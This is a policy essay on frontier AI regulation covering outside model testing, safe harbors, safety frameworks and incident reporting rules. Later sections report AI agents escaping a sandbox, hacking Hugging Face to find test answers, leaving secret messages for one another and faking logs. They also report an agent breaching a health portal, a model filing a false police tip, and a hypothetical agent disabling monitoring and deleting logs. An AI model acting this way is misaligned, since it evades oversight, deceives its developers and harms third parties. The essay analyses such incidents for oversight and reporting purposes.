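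One exception to outside testing is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no other change that would materially increase it. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could need outside testing for hacking but not for biological weapons.

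This sensibly avoids repeating weeks of work for a minor update, but the reference model need not have had any outside evaluation. Any model that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Developers could also compare each new model with the one before it, so many small changes, each harmless enough to disregard, might add up to a dangerous one that no outsider had tested.

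The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block every release. But a company that sets very high standards for evaluators may find none, so the Commission would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

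Evaluators must receive "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the word more precise:

- black-box access and minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models;
- grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability;
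- white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

They believe these levels match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not tie those terms to particular kinds of access.

Evaluators need time as much as access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a week or less. This did not necessarily breach the Code, because the 20 days are only an example and the Code allows exceptions. But Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Deeper access can compensate a little for lack of time, since token probabilities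 give more precise results from fewer samples, but extra documents hardly help evaluators who have no time to read them.

Longer evaluations can also delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers working without a company's invitation have found serious flaws in released models, including jailbreaks in less common languages and ways to remove safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. Yet *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service for many products prohibited such work. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, repeatedly lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing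 that it reproduced copyrighted images.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers for breaking its terms or under American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing copy protection. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an independent appeal when it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

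To keep criminals from passing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues would make the protection depend on how people behave. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, and a company could not be the sole judge of good faith. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide within hours whether to block someone asking about nerve agents. For such cases, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Advance approval seems better for research on weapons, where the results themselves can be dangerous.

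"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" bases its claim that researchers stay silent out of fear largely on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, which the paper acknowledges is an imperfect sample. But a safe harbor is easy for companies to offer, and OpenAI widened its own after reading an early draft.

A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But much AI safety research, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous advice, is not security research in the usual sense. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments issue guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

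No American state has clearly enacted a safe harbor for outside testers. The Illinois act protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outsiders who test a product. CSIS does not list a safe harbor among the measures that recur in the nine texts it compared.

The EU Code comes closest. Unless a model counts as similarly safe, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues suggested. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

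This offers better access than a safe harbor alone, since ordinary researchers can use only the public product. But it protects only evaluators the company selects under its own published criteria, so a student who tests a chatbot without applying is not covered. The Code is also voluntary, so even a selected evaluator may find it hard to enforce the promise in court.

### Objections to outside audits

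Qualified auditors are scarce. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others, says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that a legal duty creates steady demand, and that Illinois gave the market about eighteen months to prepare. This argument is more convincing for compliance audits, which an accounting firm could carry out with a few technical specialists. It takes longer to train people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and developers want to hire the same people. Staff shortages inside the companies also matter, because someone has to set up secure access and answer the auditors' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would save some staff time.

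The risk of leaks and misuse is a more serious objection to model testing. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and fuller access might let someone reconstruct part of it. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Casper and colleagues respond with precedents from other industries. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict contracts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They add that auditors may be a smaller risk to a developer's trade secrets than its own employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit. Illinois already allows several of the usual precautions. A developer may restrict auditors' note-taking, bind them to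 confidentiality and require them to read documents on its premises.

These replies largely answer the worry about compliance audits, but they are less complete for white-box testing. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet built a remote interface that is both secure and flexible enough. Until someone does, on-site work is the safer choice for the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often accept outside evaluations voluntarily. That inference is weak, since companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access on terms they chose.

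The hardest objection is that a developer that selects and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, forbids the developer to make payment depend on the findings, and requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

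Financial auditing in the United States has the same arrangement, but with more safeguards. Auditors of public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and follow its standards, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on their independence. The Illinois act creates no register of AI auditors and no body to supervise them. Evaluators who test models may face a stronger pressure than money, because a developer can refuse future access to one who publishes embarrassing results.

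A regulator could assign the auditors instead and bill the companies. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, since its emergency management agency will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. The agency would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

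## Who must show that a model is safe

In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a large developer has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. If the developer set its danger threshold too high, it can pass the audit even if its model is unsafe.

Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to prove that their models were safe enough, and governments to decide what counted as enough. The EU and the three American states have adopted parts of this, but they mostly let developers decide what counts as safe enough.

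### Four documents and one imaginary model

Safety cases, safety frameworks, risk assessments and if-then commitments are easy to confuse, partly because companies often combine them. Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it through a chat service. With its safeguards switched off, Heron correctly diagnoses 60% of the failed virology experiments in a test, compared with 40% for human specialists. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

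Two years before it trained Heron, the company made an if-then commitment not to release any model that beat specialists on this test until outside testers had tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. Heron beat the specialists, so the commitment applies to it.

The safety framework is the longer document that contains the promise. It covers all the company's models and all the severe risks the company tracks, and explains how often staff run tests, what security is needed and who makes the final decision. The company can write it before Heron exists.

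A risk assessment is about Heron itself. The staff have to get from a test score to an estimate of harm, and one simple way is to multiply three numbers:

R = N × p × d

N is the number of people each year who would seriously try to use Heron for a biological attack, p is the share of them who would get past its safeguards, and d is how much Heron's help would raise each person's chance of success. If N is 100, p is 10% and d is 0.00009, then:

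R = 100 × 0.1 × 0.00009 = 0.0009

That is an extra risk of about 1 in 1,100 each year. The calculation can't settle whether this is acceptable.

In a safety case, the company would argue that Heron is acceptably safe in this particular chat service. If the government had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the company would first have to improve its safeguards until no more than about 1 in 90 attackers got past them. It would then have to defend claims such as these:

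- attackers can't steal Heron's weights, so they have to use the chat service;
- no more than 100 people a year will seriously try;
- no more than 1 in 90 of them will get past the safeguards;
- Heron's help raises each person's chance of success by no more than the company estimates.

Bengio and colleagues wanted the claims in a safety case to be falsifiable, so that an official who disproved one could reject the whole argument. If the company later decided to publish Heron's weights, it would need a new safety case. The claim about theft would no longer matter, because anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

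*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains other arguments that developers can use. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Heron's test score makes that hard to believe. A control argument, like the one above, is that safeguards will prevent harm even if the model has the capability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This argument matters more for loss of control than for Heron, where the danger comes from the user.

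Safety cases have weaknesses too. Nobody knows the real values of N, p and d, so a company that wanted a particular answer could choose inputs to get it. Even honest authors can miss a hazard if they already believe the product is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

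Government experts could catch such mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test models reliably themselves. This was one reason they wanted to place the burden on developers. Shifting the burden only partly solves the problem, because an official also needs considerable expertise to find a flaw in a 200-page argument written by the people who built the model.

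### What the laws require instead

An early version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came fairly close to a safety case, but it would have left the judgment to the developer. A developer could have made a "positive safety determination" about a model if, roughly, it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for error.

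SB 53 has no such provision. The California State Assembly described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois followed the same pattern, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists safety frameworks among the main elements of all three laws. CSIS found a duty or commitment to have a framework in all nine texts it compared.

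California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The EU's list is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Topic | SB 53: the developer describes how it approaches | EU Code: the developer commits to include |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Defining and assessing them | Measurable levels for the main risks, with at least one the model has not reached |
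| Safeguards | Applying them in response to test results | The safeguards it would need at each level |
| Decision to go ahead | Reviewing risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons |
| Timing of tests | Not specified | The points in a model's life that trigger extra tests, with reasons |
| Forecasts | Not specified | When it expects a model to pass the highest level reached so far |
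| Outsiders | Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions |
| Responsibility | Making sure staff carry out the framework | Who assesses and reduces each risk |
| Changes | Revising the framework | Revising the framework |
| Other topics | Industry standards, security of weights, safety incidents, risks from internal use | A general account of how it assesses and reduces risk |

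One document can cover both lists. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53.

The two sets of rules would treat Heron's developer differently. In California, the company could set its threshold at twice the specialists' score, a level Heron has not reached, and release the model with no extra safeguards. It would have to publish the threshold and avoid misleading anyone about the risk, but would not have to show that the threshold was low enough.

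Under the Code, the company would also have to explain how its levels keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests had missed some of Heron's ability or users found a way around the safeguards. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could not go ahead with development, release or use until it had fixed the problem.

Before release, the developer must also send a detailed justification for accepting the risk to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, much closer than anything in the American laws. The main difference from what Bengio and colleagues wanted is that the company, not the government, sets the risk limit.

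### Who can reject a framework

In California, only the attorney general can sue over a framework. If a company leaves out one of the ten topics, the attorney general has a fairly clear case, because AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". A company that covered every topic but set careless thresholds would be much harder to challenge. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risks from internal use, but the law gives it no express power to reject a framework.

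The attorney general can also sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If Heron's developer had written that it "may" ask outsiders to test its safeguards, not asking them would hardly count as one.

The EU's AI Office has more room to disagree. It receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Office could therefore decide that Heron's developer had accepted too much risk, even if the company had completed every step. But it would have to argue this without an official limit on risk, because neither the Act nor the Code sets one.

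### Trust but verify

The ideas behind SB 53 come largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested from experts in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, drawing on the history of other industries, including energy and consumer products. They argued that policy should use developers' expertise, because developers know the most about their own models, but that independent parties should be able to check developers' safety claims and risk assessments.

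The Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, published in November 2026 by Singer, Ziosi and others, describes a division of work in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Officials can later use this evidence to improve policy.

More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie study still treated some basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be. The state can't verify a company's promise to "take appropriate steps" against biological risks, but if the company names a test, a score and a safeguard, an outsider can at least check whether it did what it promised.

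So far, California has relied more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, but SB 53 mostly lists topics to cover. It also gives officials no express right to test a model, and it leaves the use of outside evaluators up to the developer.

The Carnegie study is a guide to making this approach work and isn't an independent verdict on whether the approach is right. Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and helped write the second, now works at Anthropic, as disclosed in the study.

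Even some AI companies have asked for stronger laws. In August 2026 OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Many companies first wrote frameworks to keep a voluntary promise they made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By the time Stelling and colleagues finished their study, 12 companies had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

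Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a model of risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

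| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

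Cohere came last with 8%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

Every company did badly at defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the companies had a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, that would be equivalent to Heron's 1 in 90.

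Companies also had almost no plans for finding kinds of risk that nobody had thought of yet. Nine scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

Most promises to stop development left room for the company to change its mind, and no company scored above 50% on this criterion. In their frameworks, some companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. Anthropic allowed for weaker safeguards if another company had developed similar dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is reasonable for a single company, since its caution might achieve little. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can lower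 the standard for all.

These grades assess a company's documents, and its practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a process whether or not it is any good, so a developer could score well for a precise threshold that was far too high.

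Other graders rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it also considered what companies do outside their frameworks. The exact order therefore matters less than the gaps nearly all the frameworks share.

### Frameworks that companies have weakened

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks soon after the EU's duties began in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the new versions to 20 August and 22 September. Stelling and colleagues found that both companies had weakened some of their commitments without clearly explaining why.

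In its draft safety policy of February 2025, xAI set specific capability thresholds and committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. It then released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. By August, xAI had omitted the thresholds from the final version and said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

Google DeepMind's example of a dangerous speed-up had been a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with a speed-up from "historical rates", without giving a number. It also stopped naming the three internal councils that would oversee its decisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may reflect lessons learned, or may affect only what a company discloses. Outsiders can't tell whether either is true unless the company explains the changes.

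SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code similarly requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

Anthropic revised its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It removed its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues, who had graded the previous version, note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. This revision was much more transparent than the earlier ones. But a company can comply with California's rule while dropping one of its most important promises, since no official has to accept its reasons.

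Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. If a company uses a document like that to comply with SB 53, promises that appear only in its other policies may not be enforceable under that law.

Companies that sign the EU Code commit to going ahead only if they find the risk acceptable, so they can't remove the duty to stop just by changing their own policies on pausing. They must also keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office grounds to object if one company falls behind the others. This requirement would be less useful if all the companies weakened their frameworks together.

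### Self-set thresholds and an immature science

The best argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to set them well. Different companies can try different methods, and regulators can learn from the results. OpenAI, for instance, set an unusually precise threshold for AI that improves AI. A model would cross it if it enabled a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

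But companies can also use immature science as a reason to leave a risk out of their safety frameworks. Cohere's framework excluded the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because the company considered studies of these risks methodologically immature. Weak evidence may justify a cautious threshold or more research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

The argument also explains some of the low grades better than others. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would still have scored only 39% for analysing risks, possibly because good methods for that don't exist yet. The same company would have scored 75% on governance, but the median was 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long used internal auditors and senior risk officers, so AI companies could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention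 internal audit.

Bengio and colleagues suggested that regulators use the best existing commitments to inform standards for everyone. Matching the best current commitments would triple the median company's score. Regulators would have to choose carefully, because some of the strongest commitments come from companies that are not building the most capable models and may never have to keep their promises.

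The case for self-regulation is weakest on the question of how much risk is acceptable. Heron's developer may be better placed than anyone else to try to measure the chance that the model will help someone start a pandemic. But a company that profits from releasing Heron shouldn't decide alone how large a chance the public should have to accept, because that is a political choice.

A numerical limit would not be enough by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction risk applies here too, since a limit of 1 in 10,000 is of little use if nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. For now, a government could base its rule on capability instead, for example by forbidding the release of any model that beats specialists on an approved virology test until independent testers have examined its safeguards. Officials could apply that rule without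 estimating N, p or d, but they would still have to choose a good test and decide how well the safeguards must perform.

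## Reporting incidents and near misses

A model in use can fail in ways that nobody anticipated when designing its safety tests, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report incidents as well as test results.

A good system would ask for a short early report and a fuller one later, because the people who use these reports need different things. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software, other companies that use the software need a warning within hours, even if nobody yet understands what happened. A regulator needs enough detail to decide whether to intervene. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need a thorough investigation, which can take months.

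### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each list four kinds of reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues quote both lists, and the table paraphrases them. Items in the same row don't correspond to each other.

| EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury |
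| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised |
| Breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |

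The EU's list is based on the harm, including harm to which AI contributed only indirectly, while California's depends more on how the harm came about. Suppose a model gives a patient dangerously wrong advice about medication and the patient dies. The developer of a systemic-risk model would have to report the death in the EU, but probably not in California, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and one death falls far short of a catastrophe.

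Some of the EU's items are narrow too. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a three-day power cut might not count under that item if engineers fully restored the grid.

New York and Illinois both use California's four kinds of incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, before legislators adopted California's definition. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds for Illinois.

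### Deadlines and recipients

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
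| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and Illinois require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The AI Act itself requires only that providers of systemic-risk models report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, and they run from the moment a provider learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief. The provider must then update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

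The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes neither. A developer could argue that it need not report a hack unless the hack also caused one of the four harms listed in the definition. The AI Office could reply that the deadline would be pointless if hacks never had to be reported.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Illinois's 72-hour period starts earlier, once the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, as Levi and colleagues explain. The earlier start is useful because a company can spend weeks investigating a suspicion before it is certain.

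Accounts differ on when the Illinois duty to report incidents begins. Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among the duties of large developers from January 2028. But Levi and colleagues describe it as a duty of any frontier developer, so companies should expect to report from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

New York's short form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to a summary of the act by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A hacked company could therefore report an attack that the developer had missed.

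A short description may be enough for a warning, but engineers can't learn much from it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The EU Code does better, requiring signatories to include a root cause analysis in their final report and keep the relevant records for at least five years.

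### Why most triggers wait for harm

Near misses are harder to define than actual harm. Officials and developers can usually agree that someone has died, but they may disagree about whether a strange result was a near miss or an ordinary bug. AI agents often misbehave in small ways, and if a law required a report every time, officials could miss the few serious cases among the many minor ones. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

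Developers often can't see whether their models have led to harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". A developer may find from its logs that a model has helped a customer with a biological weapon but have no way of knowing what the customer did next, while the police may find the weapon without knowing about the conversation. If a reporting duty begins only with confirmed harm, the developer has no duty to report when its information would be most useful.

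Other fields have dealt with this problem. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Aviation investigators study near misses under a no-blame principle, which makes pilots and airlines more willing to report them. Gomez and colleagues think AI laws should also require reports before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, inaction would probably lead to severe and irreversible harm, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

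Under California's deception clause, developers must report some incidents that cause no harm. For example, an agent doing routine programming might switch off a monitoring tool and then delete the log entries that would have revealed this. The developer would have to report the event if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happened in a test designed to tempt the agent into deception. This exclusion is sensible, because researchers run such tests to find bad behaviour and might run fewer if the developer had to report every instance to the state.

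But the clause covers only deception of the developer. An agent that openly ignored its instructions, or deceived everyone except the developer, would not trigger it. The developer is also the first to judge whether the behaviour increased catastrophic risk, and has an interest in deciding that it didn't.

### The hack of Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets,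 apparently to look for the test answers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

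On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, since the known facts included no injuries, stolen weights or catastrophic damage.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. An agent that fakes its logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. OpenAI could still answer that the faked logs did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Snow gave his answer before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs.

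SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader trigger for reporting. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the hack. The bill would probably have given the state a better argument for requiring a report, although OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under that law too.

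In the EU, OpenAI probably had to report the hack to the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were responsible. It has signed the Code, which explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and at least one of the models was more than a research prototype. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### A health portal and a police tip

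Two less destructive incidents from the same summer show how much the laws leave out.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

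SB 53 was already in force, but a breach with minor effects fits none of the three triggers that require harm. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in the way the fourth trigger describes. The company would then have had 15 days from discovery to report to the Office of Emergency Services. California would not have had to tell Australia. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but this list does not include foreign governments.

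New York and Illinois would not have required a report either, because their laws had not taken effect. If the laws had been in force, the answer would have been the same as in California, except that any report would have been due within 72 hours.

The best argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach comes from the EU Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which could have asked what had gone wrong. But OpenAI could argue that a breach with minor effects was not serious, or that the Act did not yet cover the model if it was still experimental. Australia's data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

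In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions from its evaluations and internal use.

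No state law required a report. California's duty covers only frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a small model like Haiku 4.5 may have used less. Even if it qualified, nobody was hurt, and the deception was aimed at the police, not at Anthropic. The EU requires reports of serious harm to health or property, but the tip ended up in a spam folder and caused none. A false accusation might infringe someone's fundamental rights, which would give the developer 15 days to report, but this one seems not to have affected any suspect.

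If officers had instead believed the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to tell California within 15 days, provided the model qualified as a frontier model and the state agreed that the company had lost control of it. In the EU, the deadline for reporting a serious injury would also have been 15 days. The model would have behaved the same way in both cases, and whether anyone was hurt would have depended only on luck or a good spam filter. A near-miss rule would let officials learn from the harmless case.

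### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues examined the design of such triggers by writing their own set of criteria and trying it on ten incidents. They based the criteria on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. The criteria run roughly as follows:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
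3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? If so, escalate immediately, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
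7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

For each incident, the researchers asked at which step, and on what evidence, the criteria would have caught it. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. The outcome could be no international action, an alert to share information, or escalation, meaning that governments should coordinate a response.

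Five incidents reached escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude and sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok. Two more produced alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The researchers discarded the other three. One was an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed. Another was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI had not caused the shooting, but OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so the criteria excluded a case in which a report might have mattered a great deal.

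By the same criteria, OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would probably go straight to escalation at the third step if the company had lost control of the agent. The false police tip looks more like the attack on the software maintainer and might lead to an alert.

From this exercise, Gomez and colleagues identified four faults in the design of existing rules.

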